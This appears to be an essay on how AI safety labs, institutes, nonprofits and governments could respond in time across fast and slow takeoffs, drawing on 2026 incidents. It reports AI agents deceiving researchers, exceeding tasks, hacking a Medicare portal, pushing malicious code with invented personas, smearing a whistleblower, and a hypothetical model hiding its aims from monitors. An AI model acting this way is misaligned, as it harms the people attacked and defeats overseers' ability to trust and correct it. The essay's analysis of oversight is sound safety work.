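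### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety staff can change what a lab does, because the company's own tests found the problem. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model instead disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

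Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, publicly explained why the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports her saying that the model fell short on staying within the bounds of a task, getting authorization and communicating with the user. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports her saying that it had gotten worse in two respects.

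Jain's prominent role suggests that her team's findings mattered, but she and the sales staff may have wanted the same thing, because businesses that pay for an AI agent want it to follow instructions and report honestly on its work. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra and had released two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it could delay one upgrade and still offer customers something new. It is unclear from OpenAI's accounts of the decision whether Jain could have blocked a release that Altman insisted on.

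The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, a few days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The stronger safeguards may well have been ready by then, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release the model that week.

A harder test would be a popular and very profitable model that showed signs of scheming, but only in tests the safety team designed. If the lab held it back, the safety team would deserve most of the credit.

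### Whether safety work at labs does more harm than good

Some critics argue that safety staff make labs more dangerous even when they succeed. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, thinks safety researchers can't keep up as models' inner workings and connections to the outside world grow more complicated. The researchers may still help engineers turn those models into useful products, and colleagues who hear about a dangerous ability may be inspired to build it.

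Ellen also argues that competition changes what employees do. A manager can tell a safety researcher to work on a product, and the researcher has to comply or get fired. Long hours with similarly paid colleagues make it harder to think clearly about whether the company is doing harm. Meanwhile, the safety team helps the lab recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

The Superalignment team shows how the last part could happen. OpenAI won praise as soon as it promised the team computing power, even from a commentator who doubted the plan. The team's supporters learned only later that the computing power hadn't arrived.

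*Several promising software engineers have asked me* is similarly pessimistic, arguing that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people and that one more researcher won't substantially improve the odds. A researcher who did make an important discovery might also be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company.

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the 80,000 Hours guide, replied to Ellen that working at a lab can be the best step for some people, even outside the safety team. The guide is more cautious and advises people to avoid jobs whose main effect is to speed up progress toward very powerful AI, which by its account include the great majority of jobs at these labs. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as protecting a model from theft, because they may do good even if the lab as a whole does harm.

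80,000 Hours accepts in its guide that safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, but admits that people disagree strongly about which research does.

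One commenter defends lab jobs by arguing that someone less skilled and less concerned about safety would otherwise take them, and the lab would get nearly as much good publicity. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of argument weak. If a lab offers someone a job, it probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so they would do more harm in a harmful job. The same reasoning makes a good safety researcher more valuable, but it doesn't settle whether the work itself helps.

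Ellen replies that the choice isn't only an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending labs, many people would immediately realize that the labs had broken their side of the bargain. Ellen also complains that readers can click through from the 80,000 Hours job board to a lab's job page without seeing the guide's warnings. That is a good criticism, but a warning above each listing would address it without driving safety researchers away.

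Ellen's argument is most convincing for the work that labs most want to adopt. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggests that the ten could win support with safeguards that improve the main product, for example by catching jailbreaks. This would avoid Shah's objection, but it would also help the company sell more AI and build the next model sooner. Similarly, reducing an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions makes it less dangerous but also removes a reason not to release it.

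Work on security, evidence of danger and monitoring for deliberate sabotage helps sales less, so Ellen's argument is weaker against it. It is also harder to get managers to approve this work, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions. A safety researcher choosing a lab should therefore ask which safety measures the lab has adopted that cost it money and didn't improve its products. OpenAI's delays to frontier research in August would count, though they happened only because another company was attacked.

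### A short lead and no public warning

A slow takeoff with frequent incidents would probably look much like 2026. Each incident would give safety staff a chance to propose measures that managers had earlier considered too expensive, but staff could use it only if they had a proposal ready and enough people to carry it out. According to etnet, an OpenAI employee who works on agent safety described the months around the Hugging Face attack as hell for the safety team and said he had missed his sister's wedding. If incidents came every week instead of every month or two, the same team might only have time to contain them.

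The pauses are weaker evidence about a fast takeoff in which a lab keeps its best models to itself. No customer would complain, and other organizations might never find out what an agent had done. Holding back a release would achieve little if the danger came from the lab's own use of the model. Managers would still want agents that followed instructions and reported honestly, because the lab would rely on them for research, but they would have less reason to stop using an agent that did excellent work and showed only faint signs of scheming.

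The shorter a lab's lead, the more of it any pause would use up. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading lab has a lead of two to nine months to spend on safety. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is about two-fifths of a two-month lead but less than a tenth of a nine-month one. They were also much smaller than the pause in the Plan C roadmap, which takes most of the lead. OpenAI has shown that it will stop for a week or two to repair its security, but not that it would stop for months to find out whether a model is trustworthy while a rival catches up. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that Anthropic wouldn't do so without a significant lead.

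The public record may make safety staff look weaker than they are. Outsiders usually hear about a pause because an incident is already public or a lab has to explain a missing product. If a safety team quietly persuades a manager to cancel a dangerous experiment, nobody announces it. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could help correct this by asking for past cases in which staff raised a concern no outsider knew about, and checking what the company did next.

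Until such cases are found, safety staff who expect a fast takeoff shouldn't count on persuading their leaders after it starts. Now, while a pause would still set the lab back fairly little, they have a better chance of getting leaders to agree on which test results would stop a training run and who could restart it. Leaders could break that agreement, as OpenAI broke its promise to the Superalignment team. But they would have to overrule a named person who had the test results, which is harder than ignoring a general worry.

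## Whether each kind of organization can act in time

An agreement to stop training after a bad test result only helps if someone sees the result in time. An organization can affect an event if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the decision < time left

Preparation can cut most of the time an organization needs to decide and some of the time it needs to carry out the decision. A lab that has already agreed on what to do might need only minutes, but it still has to notice the problem first. A response that arrives in time can still fail.

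The time left to respond to a danger is usually much shorter than the whole takeoff. If the danger first appears halfway through, a three-month takeoff leaves about 45 days, a one-year takeoff leaves six months, and a five-year takeoff leaves two and a half years.

### Three days and an hour at the UK institute

In July 2026, AISI took up to three days to notice trouble in one of its own tests and an hour to stop it. It was running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project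 and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. They could move this quickly because AISI controlled the machines and didn't need anyone's permission to switch them off.

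The three days are more worrying, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring caught the traffic only afterward. Someone outside the institute spotted the malicious code while the agent was still active. SC Media reports that this person, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and that the agent used a fake account to try to discredit him. If the maintainer had accepted the code, ending the runs an hour after the alert wouldn't have removed it from the computers of people who had installed it.

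AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it had deliberately tested the models under looser conditions than the public gets. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, which should shorten the longest part of its response.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took much longer to notice what one of its agents had done in Australia. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

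OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, which was 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days, until September 10, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the email to a public address for security tips, and agency staff first saw it about 36 hours later. After a weekend and some testing, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on September 15.

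The whole sequence took 88 days, and the Australian government knew about the breach for less than five of them. Even a perfect response by Services Australia would have left the portal exposed for 83 days, which is nearly all of a three-month takeoff.

The news also spread slowly within the government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The institute found out only after a minister's aide texted to ask whether anyone had contacted it.

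Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, but had learned that sharing even partial information was better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

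OpenAI was also slow to tell outsiders about an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki (Nolan, 2026). Some employees had known for weeks, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

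A legal duty to report would have shortened the 29 days in the Medicare case but not the 54 days before them, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Australia now plans to require reports and create an AI safety regulator, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government decided this within two months of OpenAI's email, but it doesn't expect to introduce the bill until 2027. The regulator would also oversee security controls during development, which could shorten the 54-day delay if it makes companies watch their agents more closely.

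### Laws with a long wait built in

Passing a law often doesn't give a government the power to act right away. The Council of the European Union gave the AI Act its final approval in May 2024. The act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't investigate those companies, order corrections or impose fines for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

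The Commission got those powers on August 2, 2026, more than 26 months after the Act was approved. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Illinois passed its law quickly but will take longer to apply all of it. The legislature sent SB 315 to the governor on June 26, 2026, and he signed it ten days later. Legislators had a head start because they based the bill on California's and New York's, as Dougherty (2026) reported. Companies must start making disclosures to the state in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual independent audits, which no other state requires, start in January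 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this gives companies time to build compliance programs. The delay is sensible if AI changes slowly, but a one-year takeoff could start and finish before the audits begin.

### Response times in three takeoffs

Academic publication is faster than this, though still slow. The journal *Futures* received *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) on September 13, 2024, and published it online 155 days later. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) had also posted a preprint.

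The table separates warnings, published findings and binding decisions, because an organization may be quick at one and unable to do another. The times come from different events, so they are examples and not averages.

| Organization | Warning | Published finding | Binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab: OpenAI | 83 days from the Medicare breach to the email | 44 days from the end of the Hugging Face attack to its technical report | At most 36 days from the end of that attack to a training pause |
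| Government institute: AISI | Up to 3 days from the first unsanctioned action to an internal alert | 10 days from the first action to a public account | 1 hour from the alert to the end of its own test |
| Nonprofits: METR and Redwood | 3 days from starting work to a private draft | 44 days from the end of the Hugging Face attack to their report | No power to make one |
| Academic group: Gruetzemacher and colleagues | No comparable case | 155 days from submission to publication | No power to make one |
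| Policy think tank | No comparable case | No comparable case | None of its own; New York's RAISE Act took 28 months from first draft to effective date |

The fastest binding decision took AISI an hour, but it applied only to AISI's own machines. AISI can't order a lab to stop training. A think tank's response time is hard to measure because it depends on how quickly legislators act.

The next table assumes that the danger appears halfway through the takeoff and that each response starts immediately and takes as long as before.

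| Response | Three-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute notices and stops its own dangerous test | In time | In time | In time |
| A nonprofit publishes an investigation | About a day to spare | In time | In time |
| A lab notices a breach and warns the victim | Too late | In time | In time |
| A journal publishes a finished paper | Too late | About four weeks to spare | In time |
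| A state starts audits under a law it has just signed | Too late | Too late | About a year to spare |
| The EU gets enforcement powers under a law it has just approved | Too late | Too late | Less than four months to spare |

Even these results overstate how well these organizations can keep up. A nonprofit that publishes its report with a day to spare leaves almost no time for anyone to act on it. The figure for the EU leaves out the time before the Act's approval. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so the whole process took longer than a five-year takeoff.

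But the EU won't have to repeat that process for every danger. If takeoff started in 2027, the Commission would already have its powers and could skip the 26-month wait, though it would still need enough staff to use those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

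### What players did in Intelligence Rising

None of these incidents forced a government or company to decide what to do about AI that could transform the world. A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising lets people practice such decisions. Two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team can take two policy actions and choose which AI research to fund. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' moves, and a facilitator determines what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

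Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Government teams were usually slow and mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI had caused. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were pursuing the most advanced AI in the game. When governments negotiated under time pressure near the end, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. When they did draft an agreement in a hurry, someone often broke it.

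In the games, company teams talked a lot about safety but often cut corners near the end of the race. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Some players agreed to pause development earlier, and those games often turned out better. This fits the case for agreeing on a pause before anyone is about to win.

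In early versions of the games, the designers also tried including teams that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it. These teams had few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome much. Nonprofits, universities and think tanks are in a similar position unless a lab or government is ready to use their work.

The games are limited evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they filled out record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which made slow governments partly an assumption. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, many with an interest in AI risk. Each turn covered two years, so the games can't show whether a minister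 would answer an urgent call the same day.

The refusal to delay is stronger evidence, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator suggested it. One might also expect players who worried about AI risk to choose a delay more often than real executives would. But nobody gets hurt if a game ends badly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their real training, though only briefly and after incidents.

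Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments prepare drastic options in advance, including nationalization, with ample safeguards. That advice makes sense even if the games exaggerate how slow governments are, because the only loss would be the time lawyers spent on the preparation.

### Governments that acted within days

One objection is that governments can move very fast in an emergency. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. That Sunday, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer announced that depositors would get all their money, even though many of the deposits were far above the usual insurance limit.

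They could do this over a weekend because Congress had created an exception to the limit in 1991. The law specified who had to approve using the exception, and the deposit insurer had staff who knew how to take over a failed bank. The emergency was also obvious, since customers were trying to withdraw tens of billions of dollars. A lab's model could start sabotaging its successor without any public sign like that.

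Services Australia also acted quickly once it had confirmed the flaw in the Medicare portal, taking the portal offline the same day with help from its own testers and a 24-hour security center. But the agency was switching off its own website, whereas Australian officials who wanted to talk to OpenAI's security team in San Francisco had to schedule a call for five days later, according to Information Age.

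To stop a dangerous training run within days, a government would need to already have an emergency plan, backed by legal powers and sources of warning other than the lab. It would also need advisers who could judge the evidence over a weekend, a contact at the lab who would answer immediately, and someone to check that the lab had obeyed. The European Commission has had some of these legal powers only since August 2026, and nobody knows how fast it would use them in an emergency.

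### Faster work with AI

A second objection is that AI will speed up outsiders as well as labs. AISI has already used automated scanning to search the records of its 122 runs, though experts also checked them by hand. OpenAI is using its models to look for other incidents in about 50 petabytes of data. The search takes around 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At that price, the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months would last about 142 days if METR spent it on nothing else.

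Investigating one incident takes far fewer resources, but even with AI's help, METR and Redwood took 28 days from their agreement with OpenAI to publish their 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

Another 16 days had passed between the end of the attack and the agreement. If better AI had made everything after the agreement ten times as fast, the investigators would have published about 19 days after the attack ended instead of 44, and they would have spent most of that time waiting for permission to start. An agreement signed before the attack would have saved the 16 days without better AI. With both, they could have published in about three days.

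Even three days may be optimistic, because people would still have to wait for records and check the AI's work. In a fast takeoff, the lab might also have replaced the model by the time the report came out.

AI could help outsiders more with data they already have. Services Australia could use AI to monitor its servers for intruders and read its security inbox overnight, without asking OpenAI for anything. In the Medicare case, reading the inbox faster would have saved at most 36 hours, while spotting the intrusion in June could have saved almost three months.

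For other work, outsiders would need to arrange access to models and records before takeoff and set aside money for computing power. They would also need an AI they could trust to examine other AIs, or at least a practiced way to check its work. These preparations would help little if the next step were a vote or a waiting period. AI could draft an audit law in minutes and help companies prepare for it in weeks, but Illinois's auditors would still start in January 2028 unless the legislature chose an earlier date.

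## How the work could be divided among them

People in AI safety go where they can find funding, colleagues and work they believe in. Nobody assigns jobs across the whole field, so the way people are spread now may not suit either a fast or a slow takeoff.

The broadest recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the field at about 1,100 full-time staff or the equivalent, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy and advocacy. Grouping its entries by kind of organization gives these approximate totals:

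| Kind of organization | Staff in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy think tanks, advocacy groups and similar bodies | 350 | Encode AI, Forethought |
| Independent nonprofits doing technical work | 260 | METR, Redwood Research |
| Academic groups | 170 | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Government bodies | 140 | AISI, the European AI Office |
| Frontier labs | 110 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
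| Smaller companies | 70 | Goodfire |

The author looked at each organization's website, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that the 2025 edition had also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. The author replied that a change in method explained part of the revision.

Safety staff are hardest to count at the labs. When the labs declined to give figures to a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her March 2026 column.

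The two counts differ partly because their definitions of safety work differ. The 2025 count includes 40 people at Anthropic, on teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai found 119 there, using a much wider definition that included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Anthropic said even this figure "materially understates" the true number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their estimates too low, but none of the three offered a better number.

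Labs employ between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the field (110 of 1,100, or 373 of about 1,360), depending on which lab figure is right. A wider definition would include more people outside the labs too, so most people in the field probably work outside them.

The technical side of the field has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would be almost seven times as large after a ten-year takeoff, but only 10% larger after a six-month one. In a fast takeoff, people already in the field at the start would therefore do most of the work.

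### Which tasks should change hands

| Task | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Labs lead, using their own AI; academics and nonprofits supply what they finished earlier | Academics and nonprofits lead; labs supply models and computing power |
| Testing models for danger | Labs lead; embedded evaluators and government institutes support them | Government institutes lead; nonprofits and academics support them |
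| Applying methods in training | Labs lead; nonprofits supply exportable research | Labs lead; nonprofits and academics supply exportable research |
| Outside checking of labs | Nonprofits that already have access lead; government institutes support them | Nonprofits lead; government institutes and academics support them |
| Emergency decisions | Lab leaders act first; governments support them with powers they already have | Governments lead; labs and institutes advise them |
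| Lawmaking | Legislatures lead, before takeoff starts; think tanks draft | Legislatures lead, throughout takeoff; think tanks draft and revise |

Basic research should move toward the labs in a fast takeoff because their AI could let them work many times faster than outsiders. Testing should move there too, since a lab may replace a model before a government institute has finished testing it. In a slow takeoff, institutes have time to run the same tests on every lab's models, and a lab has less excuse for evaluating its own. Governments should make emergency decisions whenever there is time, because a lab that stops development alone may lose its lead.

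The other tasks fall to the same organizations whether takeoff is fast or slow. Only labs train frontier models, and a lab can't do its own outside checking, however little time there is. Legislatures make the laws in either case, but if takeoff is fast, they must pass them before it begins.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organizations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CNBC reported. Under the original proposal for these organizations, the government would license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Nonprofits could then keep doing the testing while officials set the standards. That arrangement suits both fast and slow takeoff if the licenses are in place beforehand.

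### An illustration: a model that hides its aims

Suppose a lab's safety team notices that a model gives harmless reasons for the changes it makes to its successor's training, while its internal workings suggest that it is trying to pass on aims of its own. This could be a false alarm. The illustrative timetables below use invented dates, though a few of the delays come from cases in 2026.

In a six-month takeoff, events might go like this:

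| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 | A researcher at the lab finds the first sign |
| 9 | Colleagues repeat the test on earlier versions and show embedded evaluators the results |
| 10 | The evaluators give the chief executive a tentative warning, and she decides whether to take the model off work on its successor |
| 11 | The lab tells the government institute and rival labs |
| 12–13 | The institute runs its own tests and briefs the government |
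| 14 | The government gets a court order to stop the training |
| 16 | The evaluators publish a report, and universities and the public learn of the problem |
| 20 | The court order expires |
| 26 | Takeoff ends |

The chief executive can act in week 10, but nobody outside the company can force her to until week 14. If AI is making research ten times as fast, the lab could make as much progress in those four weeks as it used to make in 40. Academics hear about the problem with ten weeks left, which is enough time to send the lab comments but probably not to finish a study.

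The court order may be the least realistic part. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic privately promoted a draft federal bill that would require the Commerce Secretary to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would last 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

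Signs that a model is hiding its aims would probably fail that test, because nobody could say what the model was going to do or when. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court as well, so that one reluctant official couldn't block every case. He is campaigning against the proposal but grants that Anthropic has good reason not to give a hostile administration wide discretion.

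Competition law could also delay the warning to rival labs in week 11. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need an exemption for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's lawyers might still want an explicit one before they let engineers describe an unreleased model to a competitor.

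In a ten-year takeoff, many more people would have time to study the same sign:

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | A researcher at the lab finds the first sign; evaluators confirm it within weeks, and the lab publishes the method |
| 4 | Universities repeat the test on open-weight models and find out which signs are false alarms |
| 5 | A nonprofit builds a benchmark, and labs use AI agents to train the behavior away |
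| 6 | A government institute finds that new models pass the public benchmark but fail a version it kept secret |
| 7 | Labs and academics look for a better fix; a think tank drafts a law requiring secret tests before a model may help train its successor |
| 8 | The legislature passes the law |
| 9 | The law takes effect |
| 10 | Outside auditors report on the first year of tests, and takeoff ends |

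Without the institute's secret test, the labs would have thought they had solved the problem in year 5. In the slow version, others have a chance to catch that mistake, but only if the institute has prepared the secret test and has access to the new models. Labs could also have used the models for a year before anyone discovered the fix had failed.

In both versions, dividing the work carefully among outsiders helps only if a researcher at the lab finds the first sign and is willing to report it.

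### Going where access will be

Instead of consulting a table, someone could simply go wherever people will have the best models. Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) describe the attraction in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. OpenAI's staff use models months ahead of the public's, and friends and colleagues of the two writers have left prestigious academic posts, including some at the writers' own universities. Frazier and Chandar stayed because they fear society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

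The rule also requires guessing which lab will matter. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of the current leading American labs will very likely have done it. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken those labs, and by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead. Someone who joined a lab in 2026 for its access could find by 2035 that it no longer has the best models.

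Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower if it comes later. The advice to go where access will be therefore best suits people who expect a fast takeoff soon. Even they could become embedded evaluators instead of joining a lab.

### Doing what others won't do

A lab will keep paying for safety monitoring as long as an extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Suppose it would stop at $100 million. If a nonprofit gives it $20 million worth of the same monitoring, the lab can cut its own spending to $80 million and be no safer than before.

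By this reasoning, outsiders do the most good by working on what labs won't pay for, such as policy advocacy, ambitious alignment research and technology to verify treaties. The attack on Hugging Face strengthened this argument because it gave labs more reason to buy ordinary safeguards themselves. Shlegeris made a similar point in 2022 about guessing what industry would leave undone.

The argument is weaker if the lab can't or won't adjust. A free tool might be the only safeguard at a careless lab that had planned to spend nothing. A lab may also pay for work that improves its test scores without making the model more trustworthy, so it matters whether the people doing the work care about the difference. The rule is more reliable in a slow takeoff, because in a fast one customers don't see the internal models and can't punish a lab for failures they never hear about.

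A more extreme version is that outsiders shouldn't prevent small accidents, because visible accidents alarm companies and governments into doing more. On this view, strong safeguards would clearly be worth having only once AI becomes capable of taking over, since a failure might then come too late to serve as a warning.

That is a poor reason to withhold a safeguard that works. Nobody knows when AI will cross that line, and the victims of a "small" accident didn't agree to be part of a warning. Governments may also draw the wrong lesson from the accident. But the argument supports having advocates ready to explain an accident to officials when it happens, with a draft law already written.

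### Keeping several approaches going

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes plans in which every step has to work. It lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. For example, AI has to improve without unexpectedly large jumps, tests have to reveal dangerous abilities, and an AI good enough to solve alignment must not itself be an existential threat.

If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. Three unrelated plans, each with a 43% chance, would give an 82% chance that at least one worked. The essay acknowledges that Google's plan has some of this breadth, because it tries both to keep a model from pursuing bad aims and to limit the damage if it does. The essay also suggests that governments require companies to have different plans for different takeoff speeds.

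But organizations that look separate can fail for the same reason. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second evaluator adds nothing.

Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. It found that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and that some people have held roles at more than one of them. For instance, a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding advisor at Transluce. OpenAI has chosen both organizations as embedded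 evaluators.

Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he is not neutral, but readers can check the ties he describes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have also attacked evaluators over their links to effective altruism. Shared funders are a good reason for a lab to add an evaluator from a university or a security firm before it adds a fifth from the same circle, even though shared funding doesn't prove that two groups will make the same mistake.

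Labs could also become more alike. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In a fast takeoff, a common standard could spread a safeguard in days, whether the safeguard is good or bad.

Ten people split among five approaches might finish none of them before a fast takeoff. A small group should usually stick to one approach and leave it to funders to make sure that others are trying something different.

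### When labs hire the people who check them

The rules conflict most sharply when a lab offers a job to someone at an evaluator. The rule to go where access will be favors taking the job, but the rule to keep several approaches going usually favors staying, because outside checking depends on very few people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. The four labs in Glass.ai's count would need about 47 more people, close to METR's entire staff, to enlarge their safety teams by an eighth.

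Each person who moved to a lab might be right that she could do more there. But if all of them moved, the labs would have somewhat larger safety teams, and the public would lose one of its best sources of information about the labs.

The principle of doing what others won't also favors staying, since a lab can afford to recruit and train someone else. Money may no longer be METR's main difficulty. Over six months in 2026, donors committed more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions that METR received in all of 2024. People who know how to investigate a frontier lab are harder to get quickly than money.

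An evaluator who gets an offer from a lab should therefore ask who would take over her work and how many safety staff the lab already has. She should probably go if a colleague could replace her within a month and the lab has only ten people on safety. She should probably stay if she leads an investigation that nobody else understands, especially if the lab already has a hundred safety staff.

People also move the other way. A former researcher said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Such people can be very useful to evaluators because they know how a lab works and what its managers tend to leave out of reports. But each departure leaves fewer people inside the lab to notice the first signs of trouble.

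Some people may leave safety work altogether. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a Financial Times report that several AISI employees went on sick leave because of stress. Sources blamed the demanding schedule for testing unreleased models and fears about how fast the technology was advancing. A fast takeoff would make that schedule worse, and an institute already running at full capacity would have no spare staff to help. An institute can't train spare testers in the middle of an emergency, so it needs to have them beforehand, even if they look wasteful in quiet months.

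### Which posts can wait

Organizations can fill some posts late. An engineer who knows machine learning could start running standard tests within weeks, and an experienced press officer can learn enough about AI to explain a report.

Consulting firms might supply some of the engineers. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examines this possibility by sampling machine-learning consultancies around the world, estimating the size of their research staff from LinkedIn, and setting a multi-day work trial. For comparison, MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, has supported only several hundred people since 2021. But even excellent consultants would need supervisors who understand alignment, and a firm that sells other services to labs couldn't provide fully independent evaluators.

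AI may fill many research jobs during takeoff. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, an organization can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without finding and training them. Donors who expect a slow takeoff can therefore save some money for AI labor, but in a fast takeoff there may be too little time to spend it well.

Other posts need people years ahead:

- the person at a lab who can stop a training run, because colleagues have to accept her authority before they are under pressure to ignore it
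- the embedded evaluator, who has to know the lab's systems and have employees' trust
- the government tester who handles classified information or unreleased models, because security checks take time
- the adviser whose call a minister will answer at night
- the theorist, who may need a six-year doctorate before she can judge whether a handoff is safe

These people can't pass their main asset to a new recruit the way they could pass on a written test procedure. A minister's trust in one adviser, for example, doesn't transfer to her replacement. Each organization should therefore have at least two people in such a post, so that one resignation or illness doesn't leave the post empty.

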